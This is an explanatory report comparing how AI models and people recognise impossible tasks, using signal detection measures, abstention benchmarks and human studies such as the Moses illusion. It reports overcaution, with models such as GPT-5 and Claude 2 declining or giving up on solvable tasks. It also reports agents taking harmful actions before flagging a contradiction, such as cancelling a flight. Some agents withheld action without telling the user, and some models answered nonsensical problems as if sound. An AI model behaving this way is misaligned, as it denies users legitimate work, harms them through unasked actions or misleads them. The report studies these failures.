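# Whether more capable AI models are better at recognising impossible tasks, and how they compare with people

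## What an impossible task is and how noticing one is measured

An impossible task is one that nobody could complete as stated, however able they are. Such tasks come up often in ordinary work, for example when two clauses of a specification contradict each other or a table lacks a figure the task needs. People who notice the flaw can stop and point it out. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often answer anyway, and the result tends to look like an answer to a solvable task. This raises the questions of whether models get better at noticing impossible tasks as they get better at ordinary ones, and how their judgement compares with people's.

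A mathematics contest has ten problems. A correct answer earns 5 points and an incorrect one loses 2. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29. How many did she get right? If she got *c* right, then 5*c* − 2(10 − *c*) = 29, so 7*c* = 49 and *c* = 7. If her score is changed to 30, the same algebra gives 7*c* = 50, which no whole number of correct answers satisfies. The second version reads as smoothly as the first, and the flaw shows only when somebody does the algebra. The 29-point version is the solvable twin of the 30-point version because the two differ only in the score.

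### Four ways for a task to be impossible

The 30-point version cannot be solved because its data contradict each other. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), a paper on problems with missing premises, makes the same contest problem unsolvable by removing data. In its version, correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them, but the problem omits the amounts. Olivia's score of 29 then doesn't determine how many answers she got right. She got seven right if a correct answer adds 5 points and an incorrect one subtracts 2, but nine if the amounts are 4 and 7.

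A question can also rest on a false premise. "How many points did Olivia earn on the twelfth problem?" assumes a problem that the contest didn't have. That premise could have been true, since some contests have twelve problems. Other false premises could not be true in any world. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) gives the examples of a square circle and a married bachelor, and separates the two kinds because a false statement can still be coherent. The difference matters when judging a model, because a solver needs to know the facts to catch a premise that is only untrue, but can rule out a married bachelor from the meaning of the words alone.

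In the remaining kind of impossible task, missing means, all the information is there but the necessary tools are not. In *Defining Boundaries*, Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024) built a test set from instructions that a text-only model cannot carry out, such as dusting a bookshelf or booking a flight. Since people can do these things, the tasks count as impossible only if the task statement specifies the available tools and nobody could succeed with those tools alone. A task can therefore stop being impossible when a model gains new tools. Zhang and colleagues wrote about models without a browser or a search engine, but a model with a booking tool can book a flight.

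An impossible task can still be useful to whoever set it. If we drop the condition that Olivia answered every problem, her 30 points can only mean that she got six right, got none wrong and left four blank. *FlowEdit* (2026) likewise treats contradictory problems as having several valid readings, depending on which conditions the solver trusts. So a good reply to an impossible task may contain a number, as long as it says that the number answers an altered version of the question.

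### Impossible, or only out of reach

A capability limit differs from impossibility in that the task has a solution, but a particular solver cannot reach it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, treat solvability and difficulty as independent properties of a task. To make an impossible maze, they take a solvable one, find a junction that every route crosses, and block it. A computer search then confirms that no route remains. A small blocked maze is easy to recognise as impossible, while a large solvable maze may defeat a solver who would have got out with more patience.

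A solver can honestly decline to answer because a problem is impossible or because it is too hard for that solver. Peng and colleagues train models to give a different reply in each case, "unsolvable" or "beyond my capabilities", whereas "I can't do this" could mean either. A model may also confuse the two, declaring a hard problem impossible or mistaking a plain contradiction for difficulty and continuing to look for a solution.

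Questions without a factual answer fit neither category. Whether contests should punish wrong answers, for example, is a value judgement. People can give reasoned opinions about it, and a model that declines to take sides has not found a flaw in the question. The broader term *abstention* covers every case of declining to give a definite answer, and test sets for abstention often mix the reasons for declining. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests agents (models that act through software tools) on missing parameters, conflicting constraints and absent tools, all of which can make a task impossible. It also tests them on high-stakes actions that an agent could carry out but should not take unasked, so a score over the whole set measures restraint in general rather than only the recognition of impossible tasks.

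### Solving, recognition, rejection, action

People often use "knowing when to stop" to mean four different abilities, and a model can succeed at any one of them and fail at the next. Solving is finding the answer to a task that has one. Recognition is registering the flaw that makes a task impossible, whether in the model's written reasoning, its reply or its internal activations (the numbers a network computes while producing a reply). Rejection is reporting that the task cannot be done, or withholding an answer. Action is what the model then does or leaves undone, which matters once it can move money or delete files.

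A model can be good at solving problems but poor at recognising impossible ones. On problems from the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics contest, Peng and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of the solvable items but flagged only 21.2% of the contradictory ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved fewer (85.0%) but flagged about twice as many (40.3%). The comparison between the two models calls for caution because a DeepSeek model also designed the contradictions, and there were only 47 impossible items. But the gap between Gemini 3's two scores is far too large for either limitation to explain. The same model flagged more than 90% of impossible mazes and number puzzles, so its weakness is not general.

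Word problems are the easiest place to see models notice that a task is impossible but attempt it anyway. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports a test of five OpenAI models whose replies were coded by hand, with separate categories for noticing that something was wrong with a problem and for declining to answer it. GPT-4.1 arrived at minus three peaches, remarked that this was unusual, and continued the arithmetic. The reasoning model o3 answered all 213 standard problems correctly in each of five attempts, but it also computed an answer, without comment, to 29% of the nonsensical ones.

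Reasoning models write out long working before they reply, so researchers can look there for signs that a model has recognised an impossible task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave models expressions such as (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 without defining the operation ⊗. The models sometimes declined, sometimes invented the missing facts, and sometimes kept returning to the gap ("maybe the problem lacks sufficient information") until they hit the length limit without a verdict. When the team interrupted the failed attempts midway and demanded an immediate answer, the models could correctly decline in more than half of the cases that had otherwise hit the limit. Many interrupted models could also correctly explain why the question had no answer when asked, but this is weaker evidence because the request itself reveals that there is no answer. *AbstentionBench*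 (2025), a large collection of unanswerable questions, also found models expressing doubt in their working and then giving definite replies.

The wording of a request determines whether a test measures a model's ability to recognise an impossible task when asked or to notice one unprompted. Zhang and colleagues asked the April 2024 version of GPT-4 to rate its confidence that an instruction was feasible. Given a random pair of one feasible and one infeasible instruction, it rated the feasible one higher about 96% of the time. The same researchers observed that models given only the instruction tend to attempt it. *FlowEdit* uses two prompts for this reason, one stating that the problems are ill-posed and one giving no hint. A high score with the first prompt is weak evidence of how a model will respond when a user doesn't know that anything is wrong.

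Agents sometimes act on an impossible task before rejecting it. In one AgentAbstain case, the user asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before raising the contradiction, leaving the traveller without a seat. Agents also sometimes hold back without explaining why. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it did nothing harmful but never told the user that anything was wrong. In tasks where the problem only emerges along the way, 74% of the failures came after the information revealing it had appeared in a tool's output. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure of compliance, not awareness. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the logs show that the information reached the model but not that the model registered what it meant.

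### Why a rejection rate misleads

Scoring a model requires both its rejection rate, the share of impossible tasks that it rejects, and its false-alarm rate, the share of *solvable* tasks that it rejects. The rejection rate alone is not enough, because a program that rejects everything scores 100%. The test must therefore include solvable tasks, ideally closely matched to the impossible ones.

Psychologists met this difficulty long ago, in experiments where people listened for faint tones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe the standard remedy. Suppose a judge senses how suspicious a task looks and rejects it when the suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Impossible tasks look more suspicious on average, but both kinds vary and their ranges overlap. A judge who lowers the threshold catches more impossible tasks and raises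 more false alarms, but is no better at telling the two kinds apart. To catch more impossible tasks while raising fewer false alarms, the judge has to reduce the overlap.

The measure of discrimination, *d′* (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread:

$$d' = z(\text{rejection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A *d′* of 0 means that the judge cannot tell impossible tasks from solvable ones.

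| | Rejection rate | False-alarm rate | *z* of each | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 10% | 0.84 and −1.28 | 2.1 |
| Judge B | 95% | 40% | 1.64 and −0.25 | 1.9 |

Judge B rejects more of the impossible tasks and discriminates worse. In use the difference is larger than it looks in the last column. Out of 1,000 tasks of which 100 are impossible, A rejects 80 of those and 90 solvable ones, so nearly half of A's rejections are right. B rejects 95 and 360, and about four in five of B's rejections are false alarms. (Somebody who loses a great deal by missing a single flaw might still hire B. That is a preference about errors, and *d′* keeps it out of the measure of judgement.)

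AgentAbstain contains a real pair of this sort. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly held back on 70.1% of the tasks where it should have, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 65.2%, yet Gemini's *d′* is higher, at 2.06 against 1.39. The *d′* and criterion values that Liu and colleagues give imply that GPT-5 declined roughly 23% of the tasks it should have done, and Gemini roughly 6%. A plain accuracy figure would not have solved the problem. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 in deciding when to call a tool, but need opposite corrections because one hardly ever called it and the other called it most of the time.

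The *z* values used to calculate *d′* are infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where the judges were people trying to tell a machine from a human, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. With that correction, a flawless judge gets a *d′* of about 3.4 on ten tasks of each kind and about 5.2 on a hundred, so near-perfect scores from tests of different sizes are not comparable. The measure also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for both kinds of task. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that plain yes-or-no verdicts cannot test this assumption, and that if it is false, *d′* changes with the threshold. Small differences in *d′* are also unreliable. Even with 263 pairs of tasks, the uncertainty on each model in AgentAbstain is about a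 quarter of a point either way, enough to account for a difference like the one between Judge A and Judge B. The difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

### The judgement gap

The judgement gap is a model's *d′* minus a person's *d′* on the same tasks, so it is positive when the model discriminates better. The tasks must be the same because *d′* depends as much on how well the flaws are hidden as on who is looking for them. A gap in solving scores does not measure the judgement gap. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* compares o3's perfect score on a selection of items from PISA, the international school survey, with an average of 41% for 15-year-olds. However, no pupils attempted the paper's nonsensical problems, so the judgement gap cannot be calculated from that comparison.

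The comparison also depends on which person the model is compared with, because a model can do better than one person and worse than another on the same task. A lay person reading about Olivia's 30 points may notice nothing wrong. An expert may feel the need to check, and an expert with an hour and a computer will find the problem. An overseer, who has to decide whether to accept a model's output, may see only that output. If the model answers "seven", an overseer who has the problem can substitute that number, get 29 instead of 30, and reject the answer, but one who sees only the word "seven" has no way to check it.

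Unaided human ability barely changes over a few years, while developers release new models every few months. So when the gap between models and people changes, the cause is usually a change in the models, the difficulty of the tasks, or the help that people get (time, software, colleagues, or another model). The gap is close to zero when every flaw is so obvious that both get nearly everything right, and also when every flaw is so hard to spot that both are guessing. A small gap can therefore mean that models and people are equally good, or that the test was too easy or too hard to tell them apart.

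### What "more capable" can mean

The claim that more capable models are better at recognising impossible tasks has at least four readings, because "more capable" can mean larger, newer, allowed more reasoning time, or better at the solvable versions of the tasks. These properties often go together, but not always.

Of the factors these sources examine, model size has the most encouraging results. Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models on whether they could tell when using a tool made sense, a skill related to detecting impossible tasks but not the same. Within a model family, this discrimination generally improved with size. The threshold for acting, however, differed even between two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, with one too reluctant to act and the other too ready.

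Newer models do not improve steadily. On AgentAbstain, OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 have *d′* values of 1.39, 1.21, 1.20, 1.37 and 1.78. The dip in the middle may be chance, but GPT-5.4 still scored no higher than GPT-5. DeepSeek's two releases show why the threshold for abstaining also matters. From V3.2 to V4 Pro, the share of correct abstentions fell from 52.5% to 43.0%, but *d′* hardly changed (1.27 and 1.32), so the fall reflects a greater readiness to act rather than worse judgement.

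More reasoning time can mean a model trained to reason at length, or the same model allowed to reason for longer. *AbstentionBench* included experiments of the second kind, with reasoning limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens (fragments of words). Their advantage is that nothing else about the model differs.

A higher score on solvable tasks is closest to what people usually mean by capability, but of the possible measures it has so far shown the weakest link to rejecting impossible tasks. Liu and colleagues checked whether a model that completes the solvable task in a pair also abstains correctly on the impossible one. The correlation averaged −0.10 across the 17 models, where 0 would mean no relation. A general eagerness to act would lower that figure, since it helps on solvable tasks and hurts on impossible ones, so the slightly negative correlation is not evidence that skill makes models worse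 at abstaining. The result does rule out the assumption that a model that can do a task will also notice when it cannot be done.

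## How well people notice that a problem has no answer

The judgement gap compares a model with people, so calculating it requires knowing how often people notice that a task is impossible. Psychologists and mathematics teachers were measuring this decades before chatbots existed. Their experiments also offer evidence about why people miss flaws, which matters because asking people to check can help those who didn't check but not those who lack the necessary knowledge.

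### Schoolchildren and the captain's age

In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), a team at the Grenoble institute for research on mathematics teaching describes giving 97 pupils aged about seven to nine this problem: "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" The problem doesn't include the information needed to work out his age, but 76 of the pupils calculated one from the two numbers. Before the test, everyone on the team believed that children consider whether the data fit the question, and one member ran it just to make sure.

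They then wrote six more problems of this kind and gave them on paper to 13 classes. Each problem ended with "What do you think of this problem?", so a pupil could give a number and still voice a doubt. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* gives these counts:

| | Ages 7–9 | Ages 9–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an age, expressed no doubt | 127 | 23 |
| Gave an age, expressed a doubt | 16 | 13 |
| Said the question couldn't be answered | 20 | 74 |
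| Gave an estimate that ignored the data | 0 | 5 |
| Handed in a blank sheet | 8 | 3 |
| All pupils | 171 | 118 |

The rejection rate was 12% among the younger pupils and 63% among the older ones. Among the children who gave an age, about one in nine of the younger ones expressed a doubt, compared with more than a third of the older ones. One child answered that the captain was 26 but added that they couldn't see what sheep had to do with a captain. This child noticed that something was wrong with the problem but still answered it, as GPT-4.1 did when it answered minus three peaches.

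Children don't reliably grow out of answering problems that have no answer. In *How old is the shepherd*, Kaplinsky describes asking 32 American eighth-graders, usually aged 13 or 14, how old a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs is. Three quarters of them gave a number. The test was informal, and pupils may find it harder to contradict an adult face to face than on paper. According to the Colorado Department of Education, some studies find that this "compulsion to calculate" gets worse with age, and others don't.

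The children did check whether the problem and its answer seemed plausible, though. Twelve of Kaplinsky's pupils divided 125 by 5 to get 25, and none multiplied. A French pupil made the same choice because 130 and 120 were a bit big for an age, whereas 25 was all right. Another French class of 28 first got a problem about a captain who has 36 sheep, ten of which fall into the water, and then one about a teacher whose classroom has seven rows of four tables. Nine pupils said they couldn't do the first problem but answered the second, making the teacher 28. The arithmetic can't have put them off, because 36 minus 10 gives the captain a believable age of 26. Tables and a teacher both belong in a classroom, but two of them complained that the captain problem began with sheep and ended with a captain.

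Verschaffel, Greer and De Corte, who surveyed this research in a 2000 book, attribute the behaviour to what pupils have learned about how word problems work in school. In class, a problem almost always has an answer that comes from the numbers given, and the teacher approves when pupils produce it. A pupil who relies on those rules will be right nearly every time. The Grenoble team found textbooks that taught these rules. One said that French armies had won 624 victories in 26 years and asked how many battles they had won each year, which can be answered only by assuming that they won the same number every year.

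Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss (2018), in *I added the numbers, it's math!*, compared how pupils approached captain's-age problems in a mathematics classroom and a language classroom, and report that their sense-making differed between the two. This fits the explanation that the rules of the mathematics class lead pupils to answer problems that have no answer.

The Grenoble and Kaplinsky tests contained no solvable twins, so there is no *d′* for these children.

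### Adults and the Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson (1981) first demonstrated this effect, now called the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts the original experiments, in which Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be flawed. Participants who had the relevant knowledge still answered the flawed questions as if they were sound 52.3% of the time, although this figure is based on only four such questions.

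People are much more likely to miss a wrong name when it is close to the right one. When Erickson and Mattson used Nixon's name in the question about the Ark, the illusion disappeared.

Speckmann and Unkelbach's own version includes sound questions as well, which makes a *d′* possible. They used 40 trivia questions, 26 from an earlier study by Park and Reder (2004) and 14 of their own. Each had a sound and a flawed form, and every participant saw half of the questions in each form. The options were the expected answer, a wrong answer, "can't say" and "don't know". In the first experiment, 98 people recruited on a German campus chose "can't say" for 39% of the flawed questions and 11% of the sound ones. Those group averages imply a *d′* of about 1.0. (The models' *d′* values on AgentAbstain come from different tasks and are not comparable.)

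The evidence counts against the idea that people notice the error in the Moses question but politely answer what the experimenter must have meant, which would make the rejection rate understate recognition. Reder and Kusbit (1991) told some participants to take each question literally and others to overlook small errors and answer the gist. If people normally notice the error and then set it aside, the literal task should be easier because it skips the second step. Instead, participants made more mistakes and took longer on the literal task. Speckmann and Unkelbach's results also count against politeness, because every question included "can't say" as an option, so participants could choose it without being rude.

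### Household problems for people and models

The studies discussed so far tested only people. The main direct comparison with models comes from *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 1,683 household and outdoor problems, each with a goal and a list of objects. GPT-4 wrote a simple version of each problem, then added a detail that ruled out the obvious solution, then added objects that were probably useless. Human verifiers judged that 377 of the finished problems (22%) had no solution.

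In one of these, the solver has to reheat takeaway food with a car engine, thin foil that tears easily, a rock, a can of soda and a cloth bag. According to the verifiers' instructions, this is unsolvable because the engine is the only source of heat and isn't safe to cook with. "Unsolvable" here means that no reasonable and safe solution exists, which is a looser standard than a contradiction in arithmetic, and someone willing to take more risk might consider the problem solvable.

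For the comparison, Tian and colleagues drew a sample of 323 problems. They recruited 252 people in Britain, each of whom tackled up to five, and ran seven models on all of them. Both groups knew that a problem might have no solution, so the test measures recognition when asked. Other people then placed each answer in one of six categories:

- A: an efficient solution that works
- B: a solution that works but takes more effort than necessary
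- C: a correct verdict that the problem is unsolvable, for the right reason
- D: a partly wrong answer
- E: a mostly or entirely wrong answer
- F: a wrong verdict on whether the problem is solvable

The table gives each category as a percentage of all the problems, including the solvable ones, so a score near 100% in category C was impossible. The human row uses one randomly chosen person's answer to each problem.

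| | Working solution (A + B) | Unsolvable, right reason (C) | Wrong answer (D + E) | Wrong about solvability (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.2 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 2.1 | 26.8 | 10.8 |
| Claude 2 | 36.2 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2 | 11.4 | 21.6 | 37.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 46.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 33.9 | 30.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.7 | 2.3 | 44.4 | 13.6 |
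| Llama 2 70B | 35.6 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 17.6 |

People answered 65.1% of the problems correctly, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4, and they led only because they did better on the unsolvable ones. GPT-4 found a working solution more often than people did, but it almost never said that a problem had no solution. Google's PaLM 2 got none of the unsolvable problems right.

Two models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did better than people in category C. They also got solvability wrong far more often than people did, mainly, according to Tian and colleagues, by giving up on problems that had a solution. This looks like the difference between Judge A and Judge B, but *d′* can't be calculated from the published categories to confirm it. Category F combines missed impossibilities with false alarms, and some invented solutions to unsolvable problems were probably put in D or E instead. PaLM 2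 missed every unsolvable problem, yet only 13.1% of its answers are in F, which is too few if about a fifth of the sample was unsolvable, as in the full collection.

The results for the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 need the same caution. The smallest has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the largest 70 billion. Tian and colleagues conclude that the larger models identify solvability better, because category F falls from 30.6% for the smallest model to 13.6% and 17.6% for the two larger ones. But category C also falls, from 8.5% to 2.3% and 5.6%. A model that said "impossible" less often would produce both changes without judging any better. When asked to check its work, the 13B model always declared its first answer mistaken and rewrote it, even if it had been right.

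The human baseline is also questionable. Graders accepted the best human answer to 88.0% of the problems as a solution, and they credited Claude 2 with correctly calling 16.5% unsolvable. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so if both cover the same 323 problems, the graders accepted solutions to some problems that they also agreed had none. Ordinary people also decided which problems counted as unsolvable, which probably favours the human side. Some mislabelling would not erase the gap between people and GPT-4 in category C, but it could change the rankings where scores are close.

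These scores are for models from 2023, and no published rerun with models from 2025 or 2026 seems to report separate results for the unsolvable problems. Researchers still use the collection, mostly to measure creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) asks models for a valid solution in as few steps as possible. *CreativityBench* (2026) uses 100 tasks from the collection to test whether step-by-step reasoning makes solutions more creative, and finds that it doesn't. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether models notice that a problem has no answer, because its judging instructions reserve the lowest of five scores for replies that are wrong about whether a problem can be solved. But the same scale also grades how well the solutions work, so a model's average score wouldn't show how many unsolvable problems it recognised.

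Models did overtake people on an older test of reading comprehension. SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, mixes questions that can be answered from a Wikipedia paragraph with more than 50,000 similar-looking questions that can't. People scored about 89 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the best system at the time scored about 66. In 2019, systems built on Google's language model BERT passed the human score. They had trained on tens of thousands of questions written in the same way, and the score covers finding answers as well as declining to give one. The result therefore showed that a model could learn to reject one familiar kind of impossible question, but not that it would notice an unfamiliar kind without being told to look.

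### Failing to check, or unable to check

Ignorance explains very little of the Moses illusion. In their second experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach followed the quiz with plain questions such as "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" The 200 participants, recruited through an American online platform, knew the answer in 73% of cases. Excluding the cases where they didn't know it lowered the rate of Moses answers only from 54% to 52%. Speckmann and Unkelbach favour the partial-matching explanation, proposed by Reder and Cleeremans in 1990, in which people compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. This would explain why people accept Moses in the question but not Nixon. The French pupils who rejected the captain but accepted the teacher may also have been relying on a partial match.

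Laziness doesn't explain much either. In two further experiments, 613 people recruited on campus received no reward, 15 cents or 30 cents for each correct answer, and those on a reward lost the same amount for each wrong one. They gave 8.9 Moses answers to the 20 flawed questions without a reward and 7.8 with the highest reward. About half of that improvement came from people switching to "don't know", which cost them nothing. The reward made people more cautious but hardly any better at spotting flaws, since their *d′*, calculated from the group averages, was about 1.1 in both cases.

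Extra time has a larger effect on how often people notice flawed questions. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) gave 100 people five seconds to answer each question while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, then let them answer again without any limit. Correct rejections of flawed questions rose from 20.4% to 35.9%. Accuracy on sound questions also rose slightly, from 89.1% to 92%, which suggests that people judged the questions better rather than becoming more suspicious in general. In a stricter version, with four seconds and a harder pattern, correct rejections rose from 13.3% to 34.4%.

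Even with unlimited time, people still missed nearly two thirds of the flaws. When they did end up rejecting a flawed question, they had already rejected it on the first attempt about half the time. So people often notice a flaw at once, and when they don't, further thought often doesn't help. Under time pressure, people reported 72% confidence when they fell for a flawed question and 90% when they correctly answered a sound one, which suggests they had some sense that something was wrong.

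Warnings seem to have a modest effect at best in these experiments. Nearly all the adults knew in advance that some questions had no answer, and most still missed more than half of the flaws. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat. Changing the task seems to help more. When Erickson and Mattson moved Moses to the front of a statement and asked whether it was true or false, errors fell to 26.5%. Either the new word order or the new task could explain the drop, but it suggests that people check a claim more carefully when their only task is to judge it. Some interventions only make people readier to answer "can't say" to every question, including the sound ones, as in a study by Kamas and colleagues (1996) that Speckmann and Unkelbach mention.

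Expertise reduces the Moses illusion, as Cantor and Marsh found in 2017, although experts also overlook flaws in problems they wrote themselves. Knowledge matters more in MacGyver, where people sometimes fail because they don't know enough to solve the problem. One problem asks how to get rid of aphids with items that include garlic, dish soap and a spray bottle of water. One participant gave up, saying they didn't know how to repel aphids, while GPT-4 suggested crushing the garlic. The participant had reached a capability limit, so rereading the problem would not have helped, but asking other people might have. When Tian and colleagues took the best of several people's answers to each problem, 98.8% were correct, compared with 65.1% for one person chosen at random.

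In most of these cases, then, people failed because they didn't check the question. The adults knew that Noah built the Ark, and many of the children could say that sheep have nothing to do with a captain's age. An overseer with the same habit could do better with more time, or if asked specifically to judge whether the task makes sense. An overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge, like the person with the aphids, needs help from someone who knows the subject.

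## Twenty sets of unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench, 2025)

General chatbots did badly on unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, the reading test on which specially trained systems had overtaken people in 2019. In *In ChatGPT We Trust*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 5,695 questions, of which 410 had no answer, most of them from SQuAD 2.0. ChatGPT identified 26.63% of the unanswerable questions when running on GPT-3.5, but only 14.29% when running on GPT-4, the newer and more capable model. GPT-4 answered only a random sample of 1,000 questions, of which about 70 would have been unanswerable. The gap is probably still too wide to be chance, but the rejection rate alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 was worse at recognising unanswerable questions or just more willing to answer them.

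A test with mathematics problems put the two models in the opposite order. In *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 add a flaw, such as a missing quantity or contradictory conditions, to each of 150 school word problems. GPT-4 flagged 74.6% of the flawed versions and GPT-3.5 only 32.6%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage on flaws it wrote itself, although the researchers edited them by hand. GPT-3.5 did have much of the necessary knowledge. It recognised more than 90% of absurd statements when the researchers showed them without a problem to solve. The adults who knew that Noah built the Ark but still answered the question about Moses made a similar mistake.

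Early tests of models that answer questions about images also suggested that ordinary scores don't predict whether a model will reject an unsolvable question. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and gave credit only when a model got both the intact and the altered version right. LLaVA-1.5 and Google's Gemini Pro scored almost the same on ordinary questions (74.4% and 72.7%), but 0.6% and 25.7% on the pairs. Across all seven models in the study, though, those with better ordinary scores tended to do better on unsolvable questions when the prompt gave no hint (correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8). The early evidence was therefore mixed, and each study covered only a few kinds of question.

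### What the benchmark contains

Researchers at Meta built *AbstentionBench* to cover many kinds of unanswerable question. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They added altered versions of three well-known mathematics and science tests, deleting everything before the final question in each problem. The 20 datasets fall into six categories and contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison.

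| Category | Example from the paper | Impossible as stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Yes, because nobody has the information yet |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Yes |
| Missing context | How much of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kg should a dog get, if the owner doesn't give its weight? | Yes |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? | No, it is ambiguous until the asker names the team |
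| Subjective | A moral dilemma on which people disagree | No, it asks for a value judgement |
| Outdated | What is the current audience score of a television series? | No, somebody with internet access can look it up |

Only the first three categories are impossible tasks in the strict sense, and nine of the paper's 30 subsets belong to the last three. Some of the "missing context" questions are also merely ambiguous, such as those with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. An average over the whole benchmark therefore measures how readily a model abstains in general. The mathematics and science sets are closer to this report's subject, but some of their flaws are very easy to see. For example, a word problem stripped of everything except its last question contains almost nothing to calculate with, and even the small Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about nine in ten of these.

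AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and open models with 7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B also served as the judge, deciding whether each reply was an abstention. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, or pointing out a false premise and answering a corrected question. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time and missed 17% of the real abstentions. It was also told whether the model should have abstained, which could have influenced its verdicts, though this weakness applies equally to every model in a comparison.

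The main score is the abstention rate (which the paper calls recall), the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The second score, precision, is the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so the models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered.

### Larger models

Size made almost no difference to how often Meta's Llama 3.1 models abstained. The 8-billion-parameter model abstained on an average of 66% of unanswerable questions, the 70-billion model on 64% and the 405-billion model on 68%. GPT-4o abstained on 69%, only a little more than the 63% for Mistral 7B, a much smaller open model. AbstentionBench concludes from results like these that scale has almost no effect on abstention.

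Its own table of averages contains an exception. Tülu 3 is a series of open models that starts from the same raw Llama 3.1 models but uses a different recipe for turning them into assistants. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu abstained 51% of the time and the 70-billion one 66%. Size was worth 15 percentage points with this recipe and nothing with Meta's, which had already brought the small model up to the level of the large one. The safer conclusion is that the effect of size depends on the training that follows. (SOOHAK, a 2026 benchmark that includes faulty research mathematics problems, tests the effect of scale on much harder material.)

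### Reasoning training

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the Meta team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. R1 Distill is a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained to reason like its R1 model, and s1.1 is a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The table gives averages over all the datasets. It also includes the two Tülu models before and after their last training stage, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

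| Models compared | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after rewards | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after rewards | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |

The paper's main claim, that reasoning training makes abstention 24% worse on average, is based on the first two pairs. Their abstention rates fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, so the 24% is an average fall of 24 percentage points. The relative declines were 30% and 39%.

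Both reasoning models also abstained less on the mathematics and science questions, where their training should have helped most. On two of the four sets, R1 Distill also solved slightly fewer of the answerable problems than Llama 3.3, which already solved more than 97% of them. Liu and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Song, Shi and Zhao, that also found weaker abstention in reasoning models.

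Raising s1.1's reasoning limit didn't make it abstain more often either. The model solved more problems, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of word problems and fell on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were less clear. It abstained on 63%, 78% and 60% of the altered science questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and effort hardly mattered on the two mathematics sets. Its overall abstention rate was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. But OpenAI hasn't released a version of o1 without reasoning training, so o1's result can't show what effect that training had.

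The doubts that reasoning models write down in their working are not a reliable substitute for abstaining. When the judge read the working as well as the final reply, it counted more abstentions, but precision fell. This was especially true of s1.1, which often writes "Wait" and criticises its own steps. A model that voices doubt about everything voices it about sound questions too. (Signals in a model's activations may be more informative, and a later section covers them.)

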